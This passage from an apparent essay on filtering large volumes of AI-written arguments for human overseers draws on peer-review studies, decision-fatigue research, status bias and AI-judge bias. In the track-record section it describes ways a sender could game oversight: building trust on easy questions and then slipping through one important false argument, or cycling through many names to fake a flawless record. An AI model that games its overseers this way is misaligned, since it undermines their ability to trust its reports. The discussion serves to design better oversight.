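The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, they would have rejected about three-quarters of each other's choices. After adjusting for some reviewers being harsher than others, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share.

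*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) describes a larger repeat at the 2021 conference. Two committees disagreed about 23% of 882 papers, and rerunning the process with new reviewers would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The process had not become noticeably less consistent since 2014. The analysis also suggests that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the choice more arbitrary. An overseer who can examine only a few of many promising arguments should therefore expect chance to play a large part in which ones are chosen.

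Editors making quick decisions may agree with one another about as well as these committees did. In *Are scientific editors reliable gatekeepers of the publication process?*, Primack, Descoteaux and colleagues (2019) asked ten editors of *Biological Conservation* to make desk decisions on the same 40 manuscripts. The year before, the journal had desk-rejected half of them and sent the other half to reviewers. At least seven of the ten editors agreed on 29 manuscripts (73%). If each editor had tossed a coin, that many would have agreed on about a third of the manuscripts. On average, 70% of the editors agreed with an earlier rejection and 67% agreed with an earlier decision to send a paper to reviewers.

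A comparison with the NeurIPS results has to allow for agreement by chance, which is more common when most papers get the same verdict. Cohen's kappa does this, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa is about 0.37 for the editors' agreement with the earlier decisions and about 0.33 for the 2014 committees' agreement with each other. Both samples were small, and the committees had a different task, deciding which papers to accept. *Biological Conservation*'s chief editor had also already removed the clearly unsuitable papers, which probably made agreement harder. This rough comparison gives no sign that a full review is much more repeatable than a quick look.

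Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly without judging quality accurately, for example by counting each paper's references. So they also compared reviewers' scores with citations seven years later. They found no significant correlation for the 414 accepted papers (0.05), but higher scores went with more citations for 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets. They conclude that the process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones. Part of this contrast may be statistical, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a relationship is harder to detect within a narrow range.

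Unclear standards cause some of the disagreement. In a test described in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (2026), several editors of one journal screened the same submissions and agreed only modestly, mainly because nobody had objectively defined criteria such as novelty. An overseer can ask a narrower question, such as whether one step follows from the one before, and should get more consistent answers. Quick rejection may also make the process less random. In the simulations in *Does peer review identify the best papers?*, chance strongly affected which papers were accepted under every system, but an editor could reduce the effect by desk-rejecting some papers and doing more than counting reviewers' votes.

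### When a few arguments are worth far more than the rest

Citations are very unevenly spread across papers. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* followed papers that a social-simulation journal had rejected. Those later published in other journals averaged 13.7 citations with a standard deviation of 28.5, so a small number must have received far more than the average. When value is this uneven, the share of good papers that a filter rejects is a poor measure of how much value it loses.

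The value of arguments about an AI system can be just as uneven. Suppose that, of the 100 sound arguments in the running example, 99 each report a minor fault and one shows that a system due for release would deceive its users. If each minor report is worth one unit and the important argument is worth 99, the important argument holds half of the total value. A filter that has an 80% chance of passing each sound argument loses 20% of the value on average. Now suppose that the filter still passes 80% of the minor reports but has only a 30% chance of passing the important argument, which is unusual. The expected number of false rejections rises only from 20 to 20.5, but the expected loss of value rises from 20% to 45%.

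Nie and colleagues propose limiting the share of sound arguments that a filter may lose, but such a limit would barely reflect this difference. Random checks would not help much either. If the filter rejected the important argument, rechecking 500 random rejections would find it only about 5% of the time.

Overseers have one advantage over editors, which is that they can often tell from an argument's conclusion how much depends on whether it is true, while nobody can tell from a new paper how often it will be cited. Overseers can then read even an unlikely argument if the stakes are high enough, but they have to estimate the stakes without relying on the sender, who can easily call any argument urgent.

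### Second chances

A false rejection usually delays a paper's publication rather than preventing it. According to Physics Today, other journals eventually published 757 of the 946 papers that the three medical journals rejected. Paine and Fox found that ecology papers with at least one rejection went to an average of 2.4 journals, and that each rejection added 234 days. These figures leave out some or all of the papers whose authors gave up.

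When an argument is addressed to a single overseer, a rejection is final unless the overseer arranges another review. Suppose the overseer runs each rejected argument through up to two more filters, which have the same error rates but make their mistakes independently. Only 0.8% of the sound arguments would fail all three, compared with 20% for one filter. About 14% of the unsound arguments would get through instead of 5%, so the overseer would have about 1,511 arguments to read instead of 575. That is about 49 extra readings for each additional sound argument, compared with 100 when a single filter was loosened in the earlier example. Second opinions can therefore recover false rejections with much less reading than loosening one filter.

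The advantage depends on the filters making different mistakes. Three copies of one AI judge could reject the same unusual argument three times. Journals get some variety without planning it, because their editors have different tastes. Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. If some errors are unavoidable, variation between reviewers can keep the system from rejecting the same kind of paper every time.

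Because AI systems can generate text so easily, a rejected argument may also get a second chance when a later run produces it again. This is least likely for arguments that few runs would produce, which may be the most valuable. A researcher who believes in a rejected paper has a career reason to send it elsewhere, but an AI agent whose task has ended will not resubmit its argument unless somebody has kept it and found it another reader.

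## What happens to judgement when reviewers are overloaded?

In the examples so far, readers make the same share of mistakes however many arguments arrive. Editors often say that overload changes this, and they blame reviewer fatigue. The phrase can mean that people refuse to review, that they agree but read with less care, or that their judgement gets worse towards the end of a long run of cases. The evidence for some of these effects is weaker than the phrase's popularity suggests.

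### Refusing to review

The drop in the share of review invitations accepted, from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, mentioned in the first section, comes from ScholarOne, a submission system that many journals use. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) adds that invitations more than doubled while the reviewer pool grew by 54%. If invitations roughly doubled, the average person in the pool now gets about 30% more of them than in 2018 but agrees to about a third fewer reviews. The typical reviewer on this system is therefore probably reviewing less than before, although a few people may be reviewing much more.

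Silverchair, the company that owns ScholarOne, partly blames poor targeting. Editors had the most success with people they already had a relationship with, and the search methods they used most often were the least successful. For every 100 invitations, editors spent a combined 407 days waiting for people who declined or never answered.

Older data also cast doubt on fatigue as the main cause. The share of invitations that led to a review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015 at four ecology journals, but did not fall at two other journals in ecology and evolution. The journals sent far more invitations but spread them across more people, so the average person got no more than before. Willingness to review fell even among people whom a journal had invited only once that year. People invited six times in a year agreed less often than people invited once (40% against 56%), but editors may avoid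 asking anyone who has just written a review, in which case people who refuse would get the most invitations. These counts also exclude requests from other publishers.

Few scholars who explain why they declined to review mention the number of requests. Breuning, Backstrom and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Fatigue?*, studied replies to review requests from the *American Political Science Review*. Almost three-quarters of the people who replied agreed to review. About 14% of those who declined, or roughly 4% of everyone who replied, said they had too many requests.

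Reviewers may also refuse because a paper looks weak. In *Association Between Number of External Peer Review Invites, Unsuccessful Invites, and Declined*, Ong, Weber and McAlpine examined 806 papers that the *Emergency Medicine Journal* had sent to reviewers. The journal rejected 89% of them overall, but 99.4% of those that had needed four or more invitations. Perhaps reviewers read the abstract and avoided weak papers, or perhaps editors lost patience with papers that were hard to find reviewers for. If reviewers were avoiding weak papers, their refusals acted as an extra filter, but nobody has measured how many good papers it stops.

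Some journals now reject papers because they have run out of reviewers. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes a rejection letter that gave this as the only reason. Such a rejection is worse than an inaccurate filter because it is as likely to remove a sound paper as an unsound one. It shortens the queue, but the remaining papers are no better on average. It is unclear how common these rejections have become. Hansen (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, reports that editors using ScholarOne desk-reject 2.49 papers for each one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022, but weaker submissions could also explain the rise.

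### Judging late in a long sequence

The best-known evidence that judgement declines over a session comes from Israeli parole boards. A 2011 study of 1,112 rulings found that the share of prisoners who got a favourable decision fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that mentally depleted judges chose the easier option of saying no.

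Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never made a mistake could produce much the same pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to leave favourable cases for the next session. With five minutes left, 12% of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. If 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, about 13% of the cases that fit would get one. This explanation requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take, and the original team disputed that they do. Other critics pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last. The original team replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for this.

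The parole boards may still have become somewhat harsher as a session went on, since a later study found a similar but weaker pattern. But mental depletion is a doubtful explanation. Glöckner cites a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, which found a depletion effect of 0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fall in favourable parole decisions was equivalent to 1.96 standard deviations.

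*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test on nurses who triage calls to a Swedish telephone service by rating how urgently each caller needs care. In the early afternoon, nurses who had worked for an average of 6.5 hours took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just started. Andersson and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data on 231,076 calls. They expected tired nurses to choose their own most common rating more often and to rate calls as more urgent overall. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. The study measured which ratings nurses chose, not whether the ratings were right, so it could have missed mistakes that cancelled out.

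Andersson and colleagues also criticise the earlier research because few teams stated in advance what effect they expected fatigue to have. Without such a prediction, researchers can explain almost any change over a day as fatigue after the fact. For example, they have attributed both more antibiotic prescriptions and fewer recommendations for surgery to fatigue.

Breast screening provides a direct measure of accuracy. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts as they read mammograms from more than a million women, about 1% of whom had cancer. Over a run of 200 cases without a 20-minute break, the experts kept finding cancers at the same rate, while their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55 and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The experts chose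 their own breaks, which may have protected them from fatigue. In a Norwegian screening programme, detection fell slightly over the first 100 cases, by 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and false alarms fell much more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that both groups of readers became more reluctant to call a case suspicious as they went on, but no worse at distinguishing cancer from normal cases.

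### Reading with less care

The calls to the Swedish nurses typically lasted under seven minutes, and the mammograms took about a minute each. A reviewer may need hours for one paper, so the more likely danger is that reviewers will fit ten papers into the time they used to spend on five. Few studies have directly measured how this affects reviews. The closest evidence is a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, included in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*. Forecasts were less accurate when an analyst had issued many in one day. Analysts may issue most of their forecasts when a lot of news arrives at once, so workload may not be the whole explanation.

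Reviewers who are short of time can also give the work to an AI system. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detection program on about 70,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The program classed 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Each paper had about four reviews, so if the AI-generated ones were spread at random, about 60% of papers would have had at least one. About 20% would have had two or more, and two reviews from the same model are not really separate opinions.

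Emi's company sells the detector, but his check against false accusations is reassuring because the program classed none of the conference's 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated. It is less clear how well the program can distinguish reviews that a model wrote alone from those that a model expanded from a person's notes. Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and Emi argues from this that many reviewers handed over the judgement as well as the writing. The scores might also be higher because reviewers who use AI are more lenient, or less expert, than those who don't.

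He did not measure workload, so the link with overload is an inference. Reviewers may also use AI because it is convenient or because they write in a second language. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for what it writes. Still, judging by the numbers, editors apparently can no longer tell from a completed review that a person has read the paper. Busy reviewers used to have to decline or send a short report, so the editor could see the problem. AI-written reviews are longer than human ones, so a reviewer who paid little attention now looks diligent. A later section discusses whether AI reviews are any good, but checking a particular one can take as much work as reviewing the paper.

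### How overload can feed itself

Careless review may also attract more papers. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) models a leading journal with room for a fixed share of papers. Authors know roughly how good their work is. Acceptance is worth *v* to them, and submitting carries a burden *c*, which includes the delay if the journal rejects the paper. They submit when their chance of acceptance is above *c*/*v*. If acceptance is worth five times the burden of submitting, they submit when that chance is above 20%.

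Accurate reviewers discourage weak submissions because their authors expect rejection. Suppose an author with a weak paper has a 15% chance of acceptance under careful review and doesn't submit it. If reviews become more random and the chance rises to 25%, the author will submit. If enough authors do the same, the reviewers' load grows, which makes reviews even more random and attracts more weak papers.

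Bergstrom and Gross think this loop is unlikely to continue until everyone submits everything. In their examples, submissions level off, but at a higher number than if load did not affect accuracy. Having several leading journals adds to the load, because authors can try again elsewhere, and they learn little about their paper from a rejection when reviews are noisy.

Bergstrom and Gross assume in their model that reviews get less accurate as load rises, but they did not measure this. The assumption is plausible, since editors must either ask more of their best reviewers or turn to less suitable ones. The NeurIPS experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt it, because committees disagreed about as often in 2021 as in 2014, although the conference had grown greatly. However, the conference may have kept up by recruiting more reviewers, and both experiments took place before AI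 made papers easy to write.

Desk rejection, in which an editor turns down a paper without sending it to reviewers, can weaken the loop. In simulations with one journal, it left authors, reviewers and readers better off, although the benefit shrank as these decisions became less accurate. Journals that share reviewers have less reason to use it, because the journal that requests a review gets all the benefit, while the reviewer has less time for every journal. Teams at an AI company that rely on the same few experts would have the same incentive to ask for too many checks.

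The loop may have little further effect on AI-written arguments. If sending an argument costs a thousandth of what acceptance is worth, any argument with more than a 0.1% chance of acceptance is worth sending. Better review would then deter almost nobody, and an overseer could not count on senders to hold back their weaker arguments without charging them or limiting how many they send.

### Searching for something rare

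The extra weak arguments lower the base rate of strong ones, which affects the reader as well as the arithmetic. Psychologists have studied this with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show this low-prevalence effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

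People may miss rare targets because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say that one was present, by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies found the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data. Inattention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for common or rare targets, and attribute most of the misses to this drift.

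Suppose the judge from the first section, who was right about 90% of both sound and unsound arguments, does a quick first reading of the 10,000 arguments in the running example. The same shift makes the judge stricter, and the judge now passes only 70% of the sound arguments. If the judge can still tell sound from unsound arguments as well as before, the standard model of such decisions implies that about 2% of the unsound ones will pass.

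| | Sound passed | Sound rejected | Unsound passed | Share of passed that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before becoming stricter | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| After becoming stricter | 70 | 30 | 205 | 25% |

The stricter reader makes far fewer mistakes in total (235 instead of 1,000) but wrongly rejects three times as many sound arguments. Becoming stricter saves about 40 full examinations for each extra sound argument lost. This is worthwhile only if a sound argument is worth less than 40 examinations, and a reader who becomes stricter without deciding to has not made that comparison. An overseer who saw only the arguments that passed would think the reader had improved.

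The direction of the error depends on what the reader is looking for. Someone checking a long proof in which nearly every step is correct is looking for a rare flaw, so the same reluctance would lead them to pass flawed proofs. This could make oversight harder as AI systems improve, because people who find fewer flaws may be more likely to miss the next one.

Nobody seems to have tested this with written arguments, and the results could differ. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes widen the rarer category instead, so an overseer who rarely sees a sound argument might start to accept mediocre ones. But overseers mostly get feedback on the arguments they let through. Since most of those turn out to be unsound, the feedback would probably make them stricter.

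The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes tests of seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback helped them find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms. An overseer could copy this remedy by mixing batches of arguments already known to be sound into a reader's queue. The extra false alarms would take some reading time, but the overseer would also learn how many sound arguments the reader rejects.

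## Should it matter who made the argument?

Readers short of time often decide what to read based on who wrote it. A source's past reliability may help them predict which arguments are sound before checking them. A reader who could check everything would not need the name, because an argument is equally sound whoever makes it. The danger is status bias, which means judging the same work differently because of the name on it.

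### One paper under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this with a finance paper that two of them had written. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, and the paper was not online, so reviewers could not look up its authors. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

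| Name shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 38.5% | 23% | 59% |
| None | 30.7% | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua (novice) | 28.5% | 65% | 10% |

The first column covers the 2,611 people who replied to the invitation. The other two columns cover 313 reviewers whose invitations did not mention an author, so the author's name could not affect who took part.

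The researchers decided whether to review after seeing only the title, the abstract and perhaps a name, so their decision was a form of triage. An editor would need to send about 32 invitations to find ten willing reviewers under Smith's name and 45 under Inoua's, counting invitations that got no reply. Smith's famous name attracted reviewers, but there is no clear evidence that Inoua's unknown name put them off, because the two-point gap between Inoua's name and no name could easily be due to chance.

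The name mattered even more once reviewers had read the paper. If two reviewers judged it independently, the chance that neither would recommend rejection was 60% under Smith's name and 12% under Inoua's. The journal also asked reviewers whether the data supported the conclusions, which is close to asking whether the argument is sound. Reviewers who saw Smith's name rated the paper higher on this question than those who saw no name, and reviewers who saw Inoua's rated it lower.

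The experiment tested only one paper and an extreme difference in fame, so the effect is probably smaller in most cases. It also can't show which reviewers were right, because it had no independent measure of the paper's quality. Part of the novice's penalty disappeared when the invitation to review named Inoua, perhaps because people inclined to dismiss an unknown author had declined.

### What anonymity changes

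*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two kinds of review at a conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers went to two single-blind reviewers, who could see the authors' names, and two double-blind reviewers, who could not.

Reviewers at this conference first said which papers they wanted to review. Those who could see authors' names asked for 22% fewer papers and slightly favoured those from top universities and companies. When they reviewed papers, their odds of recommending acceptance were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times for one from a top university and 2.10 times for one from a top company. A paper that otherwise had a 20% chance of a favourable review would have a 29% chance with a famous author and 34% with an author from a top company.

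*The role of author identities in peer review* notes concerns about the design and methods of this experiment. One problem is that Tomkins and colleagues used the anonymous reviewers' scores to adjust for quality. If those scores are imprecise and famous authors tend to write better papers, some of the real difference in quality will look like bias.

An experiment at a neuroscience conference came closer to triage, because reviewers judged 657 submissions from only an abstract and a two-page summary. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, had each submission scored by two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not, then followed the papers for five years. Reviewers who saw names scored students' submissions nearly 0.25 standard deviations below other people's. Anonymity cut this gap by more than 60% and the gap in scores between higher- and lower-ranked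 institutions by about 30%.

The papers that anonymous reviewers would have chosen were about as good as the others. Uchida could rule out an average difference of more than five citations, or about 0.1 standard deviations. Hiding names therefore did little or no harm to the selection, even though the reviewers saw only two pages. But the conference accepted about 60% of submissions, so this is weaker evidence about a filter that accepts only a few.

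Other studies find less bias, or less benefit from anonymity. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts labelled with different countries and universities, and the labels made little difference. At a conference described in Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), anonymity did not raise the ratings of the lowest-ranked third of research groups. Reviewers may already treat a paper with an unfamiliar name on it as if it were anonymous.

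Reviewers at that conference also disagreed more when they could not see names. A famous name can make reviewers agree for reasons unrelated to the paper, so more disagreement need not mean worse judgment. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025) describes a test on 530 conference submissions in which anonymity reduced some inequities. But fewer than half of the top-rated submissions under one system were also top-rated under the other, and differences between individual reviewers had by far the largest effect.

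Anonymity is also hard to achieve. An early version of the Tomkins paper, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, cites software that could identify who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 publications. Hiding names doesn't seem to discourage reviewers, though. When the *Finnish Medical Journal* started doing so, the share of invitations that produced a review barely changed, from 67% to 66%, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*.

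### Do AI reviewers favour famous names?

AI reviewers learn from human writing and may pick up the same habit. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues gave nine language models 252 papers from a machine-learning conference, changing only the author's details. Each paper appeared under eight highly ranked universities and eight low-ranked ones.

Most ratings stayed the same, but when they changed, the highly ranked university usually did better. For papers the conference had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the highly ranked university the better rating in 25% of comparisons and the low-ranked one in 7%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were only 1.7% and 1.1%. But these ratings were whole numbers, which can hide a slight preference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also averaged all the ratings a model might have given, weighted by probability. Llama's average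 was higher for the highly ranked university in 57% of comparisons and for the low-ranked one in 28%, although many of those differences may have been tiny.

The models also favored authors with stronger track records. In roughly 20 to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, they rated an author with 100 publications at leading venues higher than one with none, and they rarely did the opposite.

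*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects in 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten papers from a leading journal. A low-prestige university affiliation lowered the model's quality scores by about 1% when it acted as an editor and 0.6% as a reviewer. The affiliation also raised recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2%, but had no clear effect on desk rejection. These papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection, and a name could make more difference to a borderline paper.

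Both audits used models that are now old. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov changed only the file name, which included a person's name, an AI system's name or neither. The average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, but within a single document they reached 0.85. Gemini rated one document 0.24 points higher when the file name included "Chen" instead of "Sergey", but rated another 0.35 points lower. Because the direction of the bias varies, an overseer can't remove it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

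The names of AI systems can also carry status. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, found that labelling a blog post "Claude" raised its scores and labelling it "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate selections of story elements on a seven-point scale. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.5, whichever model had made them.

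### The case for using a track record

These experiments show that names influence readers, but the influence could still be useful. Howell and colleagues call it bias because the paper was identical under every name, so the name carried no information about the paper. That follows from assigning names at random. In ordinary reading, someone who has not checked every step of an argument may reasonably trust the unchecked steps more when they come from a reliable source.

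Knowing which sources have good records can save an overseer a lot of reading. Suppose that in the running example, sources with good records send only 450 of the 10,000 arguments but half of the 100 sound ones. After the quick filter, 60 of their arguments remain, including 40 sound ones. The other sources have 515 left, also including 40 sound ones. An overseer who has time for 200 readings and ignores the source would expect to find about 28 sound arguments. One who reads all 60 from the good sources and then 140 of the others would expect to find about 51.

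Card and DellaVigna's study offers evidence that real records contain this kind of information. Among papers that reviewers had rated equally, those by prolific authors later received more citations. The reviewers seem to have been stricter with well-known authors, the opposite of what happened with Smith's paper. Fame could explain the extra citations, but a survey of specialists found no sign that prolific authors' papers were cited more than they deserved.

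Names also helped determine which proposals got attention at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It received about 80 manuscripts a week, averaging 23 pages each. Between 2000 and 2003, overworked staff sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al." in the emails announcing new proposals. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, compared proposals where this hid a senior member's name with those where it hid someone else's. They estimate that visible names explained up to two-thirds of senior members' advantage in getting proposals published, even though anyone could find the missing names by opening the document.

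Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that the names were a useful guide. If readers had simply let weaker work by senior members through, those members' published proposals should have received fewer citations than other people's, and they did not. But senior members' advantage in citations came from inside the organisation, where their status could have helped again. Patents and academic articles cited both groups about equally.

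### How prestige feeds on itself

Critics reply that relying on records makes early success self-reinforcing. In the example above, each group of sources supplied 50 sound arguments, but the overseer finds 40 from the known sources and only 11 from the others. A sound argument from an unknown source has a 22% chance of a full reading, down from 28% when the overseer ignored sources. If a source's record is the number of its arguments that have proved sound, the known sources' lead will grow every round. The sociologist Robert Merton called this pattern the Matthew effect in 1968.

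An overseer can avoid part of the problem by recording what proportion of a source's examined arguments were sound, rather than how many. This works only if the examinations are accurate. If a famous name makes reviewers more likely to think that the data support the conclusions, as in the experiment with Smith's paper, some of that author's past successes are due to status bias, and an overseer who trusts the record repeats that bias.

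Newcomers seem to be at a disadvantage in practice. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 71 computer science conferences and found that first-time contributors had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. Chen found that higher-status authors still had an advantage in desk decisions even though editors tried to counteract their own biases.

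Critics also expect busy readers to rely more on authors' names, though the evidence is indirect. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, names made no difference to proposals that a working group had effectively commissioned, which received more attention than ordinary ones. But readers also had less reason to doubt the quality of commissioned proposals, so lack of time may not explain why names mattered less for them. A direct test would have to vary reviewers' workload and show them the same paper under different names.

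### What counts as a record for an AI system?

A researcher usually has one name and takes years to build a reputation, but an AI system can appear under thousands of names, and its operator can drop any that get a bad record. Suppose an operator creates 1,000 names and has each one guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions. About 31 will get all five right by luck. If the operator then uses only those 31, an overseer will see sources that have never been wrong.

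Track records should therefore be kept for the underlying model together with its instructions and operator. An overseer inside an AI company can usually find out which model wrote an argument. An overseer who receives arguments from outside may have to rely on what the sender says, and should treat a new name like any other newcomer. Even a genuine track record may not apply to the next version of a model, because further training can change how reliable it is.

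Agreement between several AI systems is also worth less than it seems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r* is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. Copies of one model probably share even more errors. When ten copies support an argument, an overseer should count this as little more than one opinion, and when one copy makes a serious mistake, the overseer should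 trust all ten less.

A system's record can also come mostly from easy questions. Suppose 980 of a system's 1,000 checked claims were correct. If 960 of the claims were routine and 955 of those were correct, then only 25 of the 40 difficult claims were correct. For another difficult question, the relevant figure is the system's 63% accuracy on difficult claims, not its 98% accuracy overall.

A sender could exploit this by answering easy questions correctly until the overseer stops checking, then using that trust to get one important false argument accepted. Even a perfect record offers limited protection. A source that is wrong 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 claims right in a row, and the record is even weaker evidence if the next claim is harder than the earlier ones. Overseers can reduce the risk by keeping separate records for different kinds of question and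 by checking some claims without letting the sender predict which. The most important arguments need a full examination whatever the source's record.

### Hiding, scoring or revealing the source

An overseer can hide an argument's source completely, score the source on those of its past claims that someone has checked, or reveal it only after a first judgement. Hiding the source is easier with an AI reader than with a person. Howell and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer sees only the text it receives, so software can remove names and affiliations before the review starts. They expect this to work better than telling the model to be fair, because earlier studies found such instructions unreliable.

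The source may still be identifiable from the text itself. GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell's audit before the team changed the titles and abstracts. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, a simple program correctly identified 51% of the time which of ten models had chosen a set of story elements, compared with 10% by chance, although none of the models had written any of the text. This may not do much harm, since without labels the AI judges showed no general preference for their own selections after the researchers allowed for differences in quality and strictness.

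Complete anonymity also hides conflicts of interest. An overseer reading an argument that an AI system is safe would want to know whether that system wrote it. Anonymity also discards the information in a good track record, which nearly doubled the number of sound arguments found in the earlier example. Uchida's finding that anonymity did not reduce quality is consistent with this, because those reviewers saw names and affiliations, which are much cruder than a record of checked claims.

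Scoring sources keeps that information, but it takes work to sample newcomers and keep records up to date. The people or systems that check past claims should not know the source, or the scores will reflect the status bias they were meant to replace.

Revealing an argument's source after a first reading helps readers judge it, but not choose which arguments to read. In a study by Tomkins and colleagues, reviewers who first scored papers without knowing the authors changed 41 scores after learning the names, while reviewers who had known from the start changed 32. The difference could be chance, and those who had just learned the names did not make larger changes. Each group had given nearly 1,000 scores and changed few of them, so reviewers may dislike changing their minds. If so, judging an argument before learning its source would protect well against status bias, but learning the source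 afterwards would do little to correct an honest mistake.

The three methods work best at different stages. Software can first use checked records to set the reading order, without showing those records to the reader. The reader then judges each argument without seeing a name and learns the source afterwards. Readers might guess that arguments near the top of the queue come from trusted sources, so the software should mix in arguments from unknown ones. If the overseer keeps both the first verdict and any later change, they can also measure how much the names affect readers.

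## Can AI judges do the first sorting?

An AI judge is the obvious candidate for the first reading because it can read arguments as fast as an AI writer can produce them. One person spending ten minutes on each of the 10,000 arguments in the running example would need about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. Copies of an AI judge could read them all in a day. The judge would follow the same instructions for every argument, and an overseer could test it beforehand on cases with known answers.

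Sorting involves checking, ranking and rejecting arguments, and an AI judge may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. Checking means testing particular points, such as whether a cited paper exists or a calculation is right. Ranking means ordering arguments by merit so that people read the most promising ones first. Rejecting means deciding which arguments no person will read.

### Checking particular points

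Checking suits AI systems best, because each point has a right answer that somebody else can confirm. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) gives an example from the NeurIPS conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found more than 100 invented references in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025. Human reviewers had let all of them through, although an editor can confirm in a minute or two that a reference doesn't exist.

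Errors of reasoning are harder to find. Boos cites a 2023 test in which Liu and Shah inserted errors into 13 short computer science papers and GPT-4 found seven. According to *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Liu and Shah also concluded that GPT-4 was better at tasks with clear answers, such as finding errors and working through checklists, than at judging a whole paper. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, and the AI fact-checker in the 2025 persuasion experiments agreed well with professional fact-checkers.

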